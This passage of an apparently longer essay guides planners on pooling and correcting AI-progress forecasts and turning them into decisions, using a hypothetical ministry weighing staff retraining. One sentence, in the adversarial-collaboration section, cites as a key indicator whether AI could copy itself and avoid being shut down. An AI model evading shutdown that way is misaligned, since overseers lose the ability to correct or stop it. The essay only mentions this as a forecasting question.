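The risk is that the bias has already disappeared, as it may have for LEAP's superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting specialists don't think AI questions pose a special problem. In their view, AI capabilities rise together, so the misses of 2022 to 2026 may count as one large miss, and future forecasts could be too low or too high.

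The ministry doesn't have to choose between these views. If it gives a 50% chance that the panel is still too low by 1 in log-odds, and a 50% chance that it no longer is, the corrected forecast is

$$0.5 \times 15\% + 0.5 \times 32\% \approx 24\%$$

A planning team that has already adjusted the panel's forecast because its past forecasts were too low should not also give the panel less weight for that reason, since that would count the same misses twice.

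### Turning an argument into a number

The ministry made up the 5% forecast that has represented the commentator's view so far. The commentator's reasons are more useful than that number, and there are two good ways to use them.

If the argument points to evidence, the planner can treat that evidence as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable it would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not:

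$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{event})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no event})}$$

Suppose the commentator argues that AI agents remain unreliable at real work, and cites a company where the length of task they complete 80% of the time has barely grown in seven months. The ministry puts the chance of seeing such data at 30% if AI is on course to pass the test by 2028, and at 60% if it is not. Dividing 30% by 60% gives a ratio of 0.5, which lowers the trend's odds from 0.82 to 0.41 and its probability from 45% to 29%.

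The evidence here is the company's data, not the essay, because a well-known sceptic would almost certainly have published a sceptical essay this year however AI was going to progress. Suppose the chance of that was 95% if the predicted progress was coming and 99% if it wasn't. The essay then lowers the forecast from 45% to 44%. Ten more essays about the same data should hardly change it further.

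If the argument describes something that might go wrong later, a branch works better. The trend's 45% assumes that the trend continues. The commentator supplies a reason why it might break, and the ministry estimates how likely that is and what would happen then:

$$P(E) = P(\text{break})\,P(E \mid \text{break}) + P(\text{no break})\,P(E \mid \text{no break})$$

Suppose the argument is that investors may refuse to pay for the next generation of data centres. If they do, the chance of passing the test by 2028 would be only 5%.

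| Chance that the trend breaks (author's arithmetic) | Chance of passing the test by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 15% |

A ministry that puts the risk at about 10% a year would use the second row, because a 10% annual risk comes to 19% over two years. The last row also helps to interpret the panel's forecast. If the panel's members accept the trend line, a forecast of 15% implies that they are about 75% sure something will break the trend within two years. They may have good reasons, such as doubts about whether the benchmark measures office work, but the ministry can now ask for those reasons.

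A planner who adds branches only for things that could go wrong will always end up below the trend. There should also be a branch for faster progress, which METR's report on Anthropic makes quite plausible. If AI research speeds up sharply with a 15% chance, and the chance of passing the test would then be 80%, the estimate becomes

$$0.20 \times 5\% + 0.15 \times 80\% + 0.65 \times 45\% \approx 42\%$$

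*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing someone else's branches and assigning one's own probabilities to them. This suits readers of sceptical commentary, who can take an author's mechanism seriously without sharing the author's confidence in it. Each argument should enter the calculation only once, either as a likelihood ratio or as a branch.

### Counting the same evidence twice

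Much of what is written about AI progress relies on a few charts. A newspaper article, a consultant's report and a scenario may all extrapolate from METR's time horizon chart. If the ministry counted them as three separate sources at 45% each and averaged them with the commentator and the panel, its mean would rise from 21.7% to 31% without any new evidence.

Double counting distorts an estimate much more when a planner multiplies likelihood ratios than when they average forecasts. A planner who starts at 10% and applies a likelihood ratio of 3 once reaches 25%. If they meet the same finding in three places and count it each time, they reach 75%. To avoid this, they can trace each source to its data, group the sources that share data, and average within each group before combining the groups.

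Some sources copy others outright. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, examines GPT-4.5's answers to prediction-market questions when the prompt included the market's price. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of 122 were identical to them. Averaging GPT-4.5's forecast with the market's would in effect count the market twice.

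The ministry can now average the 42% from the branches, which already include both the trend and the commentator's argument, with the 24% from the corrected panel. The mean is 33%, and anyone who disagrees with it can see which judgement to change. The panellists have probably seen the same trend, so the two figures are not fully independent, and the ministry should treat anything from 24% to 42% as reasonable. The 33% estimate is well above the first mean of 21.7%, mostly because the commentator's view now counts as a 20% risk to the trend instead of a third of the answer.

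### Structured discussion

A ministry can also bring its advisers together, but in an ordinary meeting the most senior or most confident person may decide the outcome. The Delphi method tries to prevent this. Experts write down their forecasts and reasons separately, an organiser shares them with the group, and everyone revises, usually over several rounds. If the group still disagrees, the organiser pools the final forecasts. Colson and Cooke warn that interactive methods can still fail to overcome bad group dynamics.

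Experiments with group forecasting have had mixed results. In a reliability assessment for the Australian Department of Defence, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. Averaging the experts' judgements improved calibration, and so did letting them discuss and revise their estimates. *Not So Fast*, a post by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently forecast better than individuals. But in the 2022 tournament, four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's view of the risks from AI.

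An adversarial collaboration asks people who disagree to work out what would settle their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran one with 22 people, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Those who were worried put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to a top question like this to close only about 5% of the gap.

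These results are compatible if discussion mostly corrects mistakes that people recognise once they are pointed out, such as a misread question, an outdated starting figure or a range that is too narrow. Differences in how people think the world works are much harder to change. The ministry's panel would probably gain from one Delphi round, especially if the organiser asked members what they expect to break the trend. If they still disagree after that, more meetings are unlikely to help, and the ministry should include the competing views as separate branches in its estimate.

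### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now forecast many events about as well as very good human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

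On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times, the winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. But the cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. FutureEval, another Metaculus contest, sets a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

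Good Judgment disputes the ForecastBench result, objecting that the superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, and that the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also objects that many questions only require looking up data, and that nobody has checked whether the best systems just follow market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its first objection is clearly right. Its claim that Metaculus' professionals always win "by a large margin" is out of date.

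In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) partly answered the question about copying. It compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices the benchmark had supplied and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median seemed to do better, and neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. A planner who has a market price would therefore do better to use it than the forecasts of most systems. But markets cover few of a ministry's questions, and an AI forecast costs a few dollars and takes minutes, while one from superforecasters can cost more than 10,000 dollars and take a week.

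Pooling forecasts from many AI systems doesn't guarantee accuracy. Wilson found that a team of all 274 systems in the summer contest lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, a much larger margin than for the ten best. Weak systems dilute good ones, and many systems rely on the same few language models, so their errors probably don't cancel out.

Planners also need a conditional forecast for each branch, and AI systems seem to be worse at these. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Newer systems are probably better, but nobody has published a measurement. The systems can also give contradictory forecasts, because users ask them related questions separately. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026),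 a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. Averaging the two numbers makes them consistent, but somebody has to compare the evidence behind each one to make them accurate.

AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. In early summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten, and AI solved one in September. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because it then raises every AI-related forecast without working out what that progress would lead to. An AI system's forecast of AI progress is therefore likely to be biased low, as a panel's is.

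Suppose the ministry asks an AI system about its test and gets 12%. If the system cites the panel's report, its forecast belongs in the panel's group. Including it there would lower the simple mean of the original three sources only from 21.7% to 21.2%, while counting it as a fourth source would lower the mean to 19.3%. The ministry would get more from the system by asking for current starting figures and for evidence the ministry has missed. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says an AI agent can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also thinks decision makers find a bare probability hard to use, because they need to know why something is likely and what would change it.

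## Using the estimate in a decision

The ministry wants its estimate to help it decide whether to retrain its clerical staff. Retraining everyone would cost 2 million. If an AI system passes the ministry's test by the end of 2028 and nobody has retrained, redundancies and emergency recruitment will cost 10 million, all of which retraining would have avoided. To decide, the ministry only needs to know whether the probability of a pass by then is above or below a certain level, not its exact value.

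### The action threshold

Meteorologists have worked with this problem since the 1920s. A road authority can pay a cost $C$ to grit the roads tonight, or do nothing and suffer a loss $L$ if ice forms. Gritting costs $C$ whatever the weather does. Doing nothing costs $L$ with probability $p$, so $pL$ on average. The authority should therefore act when

$$pL > C \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

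The ratio $C/L$ is the action threshold. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects thresholds from studies of real decisions: 12.5% for gritting roads in winter, 3% for drying raisins, and 2% to 5% for orchard owners. They are low because protection usually costs little compared with the damage, so it can be worth acting even when the damage probably won't happen.

The ministry's threshold is 2/10, or 20%. The mean of its three original forecasts (5%, 15% and 45%) was 21.7%, so it should retrain its staff if it uses the mean. It should wait if it uses the median, which was 15%, or the geometric mean of odds, which was 16.4%.

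$L$ includes only the loss that acting would avoid, so if retraining prevented half the damage, the threshold would be 40%. The formula holds only if the probabilities are well calibrated and the planner cares only about average cost. A ministry that could not absorb a loss of 10 million should act at a lower probability.

Some measures also change the probability. Gritting roads doesn't affect the weather, but a security rule may make an attack less likely. If a rule costing 2 million cut the chance of a 10-million loss from 30% to 15%, it would save 1.5 million on average, so it would not be worth its price. Sarma and colleagues think decision makers have underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare "20%" what their own choices would change.

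Officials who write the advice should give the probability along with the recommendation. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people followed advice based on this kind of calculation only if they also saw the probabilities.

### When the pooling rule decides

The ministry's choice depends on which average it prefers, but the cost of choosing wrongly is small. If the true chance is 16.4% and the ministry retrains everyone, it ends up 0.36 million worse off on average than if it had done nothing. If the true chance is 21.7% and it does nothing, it ends up 0.17 million worse off on average than if it had retrained everyone. The disagreement between the sources is much more expensive, as the table shows for three options. One of these is to retrain only the most exposed staff, which costs 0.5 million and avoids 4 million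 of the loss.

| Average cost in millions (author's arithmetic) | If the chance is 5% | If it is 15% | If it is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain everyone | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Retrain the most exposed staff | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Doing nothing could cost up to 2.5 million more than the best option, retraining everyone up to 1.5 million more, and the smaller programme up to 1.2 million more. The smaller programme is also the cheapest option at any probability between 12.5% and 25%. All three pooled forecasts are in that range, so the ministry no longer has to choose between the forecasts.

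The ministry could also gather information by giving AI agents a sample of its staff's recent projects and seeing how many they complete. Suppose the agents have an 80% chance of doing well if AI is on course to pass the test by 2028, and a 30% chance if it isn't.

| Starting estimate (author's arithmetic) | After a good result | After a bad result | Most that the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
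| Mean, 21.7% | 42% | 7% | 750,000 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 16.4% | 34% | 5% | 550,000 |
| Median, 15% | 32% | 5% | 450,000 |

Whichever average it started from, the ministry should retrain everyone if the study's result is good and nobody if the result is bad. The study is worth buying under all three rules if it costs less than 450,000 and the delay does no harm.

The easiest way for the ministry to get more information is to look more closely at the forecasts it already has. After it corrected the panel's bias and treated the commentator's argument as a risk to the trend, its estimate was 33%, with a reasonable range of 24% to 42%, all of it above the threshold.

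### Lead time, waiting and irreversibility

A forecast is useful only if it arrives while the user can still act on it. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a paper about forecasts for small farmers, proposes that forecasters name at least one valuable decision their forecast could change at the lead time they have tested. If rainfall matters mainly for the choice of seed, farmers need the forecast when they buy seed.

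If retraining takes a year, it can't help when AI passes the test in six months. Let $r$ be the chance that the programme finishes in time, given that AI does pass. The ministry should start if

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

With $r = 70\%$, the threshold rises from 20% to 29%. The same correction applies to adoption. If the ministry had only a 70% chance of using a system that passed, the threshold would again be 29%, and with both problems it would be 41%.

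Long lead times also weaken the case for responding only once the damage appears. Sarma and colleagues think labour policy can follow observed effects such as job losses, but point out that unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislation and administrative work. A government that plans to wait for job losses before responding still has to build these systems beforehand.

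Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the cost-loss model to a planner who can wait. Their example is the organiser of a Saturday event who can cancel on Thursday, or see Friday's forecast first and pay a higher fee. Let $C_0$ be the cost of acting now and $C_1$ the cost of acting later. If $p'$ is the chance that the next forecast will justify acting, and $\hat p$ is the chance of the bad outcome when it doesn't, the planner should act now if

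$$C_0 < p'\,C_1 + (1-p')\,\hat p\,L$$

For a ministry that starts at 21.7% and waits for the study, the right-hand side is $0.41 \times 2 + 0.59 \times 0.073 \times 10 \approx 1.25$ million. Acting now costs 2 million, so the ministry should wait. In this model, a planner should always wait if acting later costs no more than acting now. But AI could pass the ministry's test before the study is finished, whereas the organiser knows that the bad weather can't arrive before Saturday.

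Irreversible spending raises the threshold, while permanent damage lowers it by making $L$ larger. If the ministry could recover an amount $R$ of its spending after AI failed the test, for instance by cancelling the later courses, the threshold would fall to $(C-R)/(L-R)$.

| Situation (author's arithmetic) | Threshold for retraining everyone now |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 20% |
| The programme finishes in time in 70% of cases | 29% |
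| Half the cost is recoverable if AI fails the test | 11% |
| The damage is permanent and comes to 25 million | 8% |
| The study will report first, and waiting is free | 47% |
| The study will report first, but starting later costs 3 million | 31% |
| The study will report first, but one late start in five comes too late | 30% |

If the estimate is above 47%, the study has no value, because even a bad result would leave the probability above 20%. Below 47%, the ministry should wait if delay causes no loss. At 33%, a modest loss from delay is enough to make acting now slightly better.

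A staged plan is better still. If one in five late starts comes too late, retraining everyone now costs 2.0 million and waiting for the study costs 2.1 million on average. Retraining the most exposed staff now, and the rest after a good result, costs 1.9 million. The last two figures exclude the price of the study. These differences are small enough that the ministry can reasonably choose on other grounds, such as how many courses its trainers can run at once.

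Jewson and colleagues tested their rule on 2,500 simulated weather forecasts. It beat three simpler rules when cancelling late cost little compared with the loss, but when cancelling late was expensive, applying the basic threshold on both days worked equally well. Their rule also requires knowing how much forecasts usually change from one issue to the next. Weather services can work this out from long archives, but AI planners have only a handful of published revisions.

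### Plans that survive a wrong forecast

Robust decision-making means choosing a plan that does acceptably well in many plausible futures, even if it isn't the best for any of them. Sarma and colleagues recommend sorting measures by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise within government and the ability to test AI systems and track their progress are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful systems are close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if they are not.

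Sarma and colleagues accept part of the common argument that governments should plan for early dates because preparing too late is worse than preparing too soon, but they warn that it can justify almost any spending. Preparing too soon can do harm that is hard to see, such as rules that favour large companies over new ones, or research that nobody starts. The action threshold limits the argument because, at a probability of 1%, a measure has to avoid a loss of at least 100 times its cost. Someone who treats the possible loss as unlimited has set the threshold at zero, so the planner should ask them for a figure.

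Zvi offered two tests for plans after METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. He considers a plan bad if it would fail should AI capabilities advance far faster in 2027 than before, or if it has no fallback in case they don't. Many published AI forecasts also leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump opposed it.

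According to Sarma and colleagues, the US government's AI Action Plan established the AI Workforce Research Hub to produce recurring analyses and plan for a range of levels of AI impact. An office like this could list its possible measures, estimate what each would cost and save at each level of impact, and start with those worthwhile at most levels.

Sarma and colleagues also advise planners not to debate precise probabilities, since defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely one is. This is good advice when the threshold for acting is very low. With a threshold of 3%, a ministry should act whether it accepts the commentator's forecast of 5% or the trend's 45%. The advice doesn't work for the retraining programme, because its 20% threshold lies between the two forecasts.

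Many of these preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines, and Sarma and colleagues treat this as a reason to start immediately with the quickest ones. Rachel Steratore, one of those colleagues, said in November that now is the time to prepare, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

### Signposts

A signpost is a measurement that planners agree in advance will trigger a step when it reaches a stated level. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone counting on slow progress should reconsider at either of two signposts, when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

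The first of these may already have happened. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes software projects in which AI agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful human work. But the code was low quality, he had spent an hour or two writing instructions, and he had chosen projects on which progress was easy to check. Officials could therefore disagree about whether AI had reached the signpost. To prevent this, a signpost needs the same parts as a scorable forecast, including a rule for who settles the question and on what evidence.

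Even a clear signpost may not lead to action. AI has passed professional examinations, and benchmarks meant to stay hard for years have become too easy for it, yet no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against automatic "trip wires" and prefer to use indicators for regular reassessment. But a government that promises only to reassess can put off every decision. As a compromise, cheap, reversible steps, such as booking trainers, can follow automatically, while expensive ones can require a formal decision within, say, 30 days.

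The most useful results to watch for are those that would surprise people. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* described a pilot study in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups also estimated how various test results would change their answers. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, which would remove most of the disagreement. If AI outperformed people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, neither group would change its view much, because many already expected that to happen.

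If a forecaster is almost certain that AI will reach a signpost, their current estimate already accounts for it, so reaching it hardly changes that estimate.

In the same study, even after a tenfold acceleration, the two groups would still have disagreed about extreme effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters put the chance of each below 0.5%, while the experts put it above 18%. So an indicator of fast AI progress may not settle an argument about its consequences. The study had 18 participants, so its results are only suggestive.

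The ministry also needs to know how strong a signpost has to be. To raise an estimate from $p$ to a threshold $p^*$, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of at least

$$\frac{p^*/(1-p^*)}{p/(1-p)}$$

Raising the panel's 15% to 20% requires a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and raising it to 31% requires 2.5. A good result in the ministry's own study has a likelihood ratio of $0.8/0.3 = 2.7$, so it would be enough in either case.

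Planners should choose measurements that will still be available when they need them. OpenAI published success rates for its agents this year and argues that AI laboratories should have to report such indicators, but companies currently decide what to release. A ministry can avoid depending on them by repeating its own study every six months.

### How far to move on one model release

Forecasters change their estimates after a new model comes out, sometimes by a lot. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered this to 15% and lowered his estimate for 2033 from 50% to 45%. By April 2026, he had raised his estimate for the end of 2028 to just under 30%.

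GPT-5 was only part of the reason for the cut. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that by then AI would succeed half the time on tasks that take people eight hours, but GPT-5's time horizon was just over two hours. The jump he had thought possible in 2025 hadn't come. That mainly made the earliest dates less likely, so his estimate for 2033 hardly changed. A reader asked whether he was making too much of a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap instead of as capable as possible, and this objection looks stronger now than it did then.

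In the spring of 2026 Greenblatt was more cautious about drawing conclusions from single models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 had both far exceeded his expectations, but he gave this little weight because some models will always be large jumps. He gave more weight to Opus 4.6 beating his expectations again soon afterwards, and to demonstrations of AI completing very large software tasks. He called his own numbers unstable, and his forecast was still too low. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had predicted progress this year would speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two.

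A simple formula shows why one surprise should count for much less than several. Suppose that single models scatter around the trend with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the planner thinks the trend's true level could have shifted by about $\tau$. After $n$ models that all miss the line by the same amount, the planner should move the line by a share

$$k = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

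of the miss. The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index with $\sigma = 3$ points and $\tau = 2$, which are plausible guesses. Each model is six points above the line, as Claude Fable 5.2 was.

| Models above the line (author's arithmetic) | Share of the miss to accept | How much earlier dates become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.6 months |
| 2 | 47% | 2.4 months |
| 4 | 64% | 3.3 months |

GPT-5 was two points below the line, which would have moved dates about two weeks later. The formula treats every model as independent, so several releases from one company should count for less. It also covers only a shift in the trend's level, so evidence that the trend has become steeper, such as METR's report on Anthropic, justifies a bigger change to distant dates.

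When a new measurement comes out, planners should make the largest changes to the forecasts closest to what was measured. Ajeya Cotra's response to METR's February 2026 measurement of Opus 4.6 is a good model. She raised her forecast of the year-end time horizon from 24 hours to over 100, although a month earlier she had given only a 20% chance to anything above about 40. But in Planned Obsolescence she kept her estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year at about 10%. The measurement covered software tasks, so it was weak evidence about the research judgement and creativity that full automation also requires.

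A plan should change less often than the forecasts behind it. A ministry that had followed Greenblatt's estimates with a threshold of 20% would have started its programme at 25%, stopped it at 15% and restarted it at just under 30%. This switching doesn't follow from the cost-loss model, in which only money the ministry hasn't yet spent counts as a cost. Once it has spent half of the 2 million, finishing costs 1 million, and the threshold for carrying on falls to 10%. The ministry should therefore finish the programme at 15%, even though that estimate would be too low to justify starting one.

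Regular reviews also help planners avoid changing the plan because of a single headline. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. A ministry could also hold quarterly reviews, adding an extra one only when AI reaches a signpost.

### Which source to weigh most

The best source depends on what the question is about and how far away the date is.

| Distance | Test performance | Practical use | Economic effect |
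|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year | Measured trends, because the starting figure is recent and the pace has little time to change | Trials on the planner's own tasks, because success varies widely between types of work | Official statistics and a "no change" forecast, because national figures move slowly and AI's effect has been small |
| One to three years | Trends with branches for a break and for faster growth, because the pace has already changed at least once since 2024 | Repeated trials, with test trends as a sign of what may become possible, because reliability can improve more slowly than test scores | Economists' conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each condition, because experts disagree mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy |
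| Beyond three years | Several models with different assumptions, because today's tests will be near their ceilings and one model's date depends on its assumed shape | Scenarios and sceptical arguments about adoption, because no long series exists and organisations change slowly | No single source, because nobody has a track record; prefer measures that work in several scenarios |

Sarma and colleagues rate common signals by how consistent and independent they are. They rate computing power and investment high, and specific dates and forecasts of economic impact low. These ratings support the bottom row of the table, as does Armstrong and Sotala's review of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, which found experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Sarma and colleagues also give a high rating to the shift of forecasts toward earlier dates, because surveys, markets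 and models all show it. That rating seems too high, since the people who produce all three read the same charts and one another's work.

The ministry is asking about practical use two years from now. None of its three original sources had tried AI on the ministry's own work, so even a small trial would deserve considerable weight alongside them.
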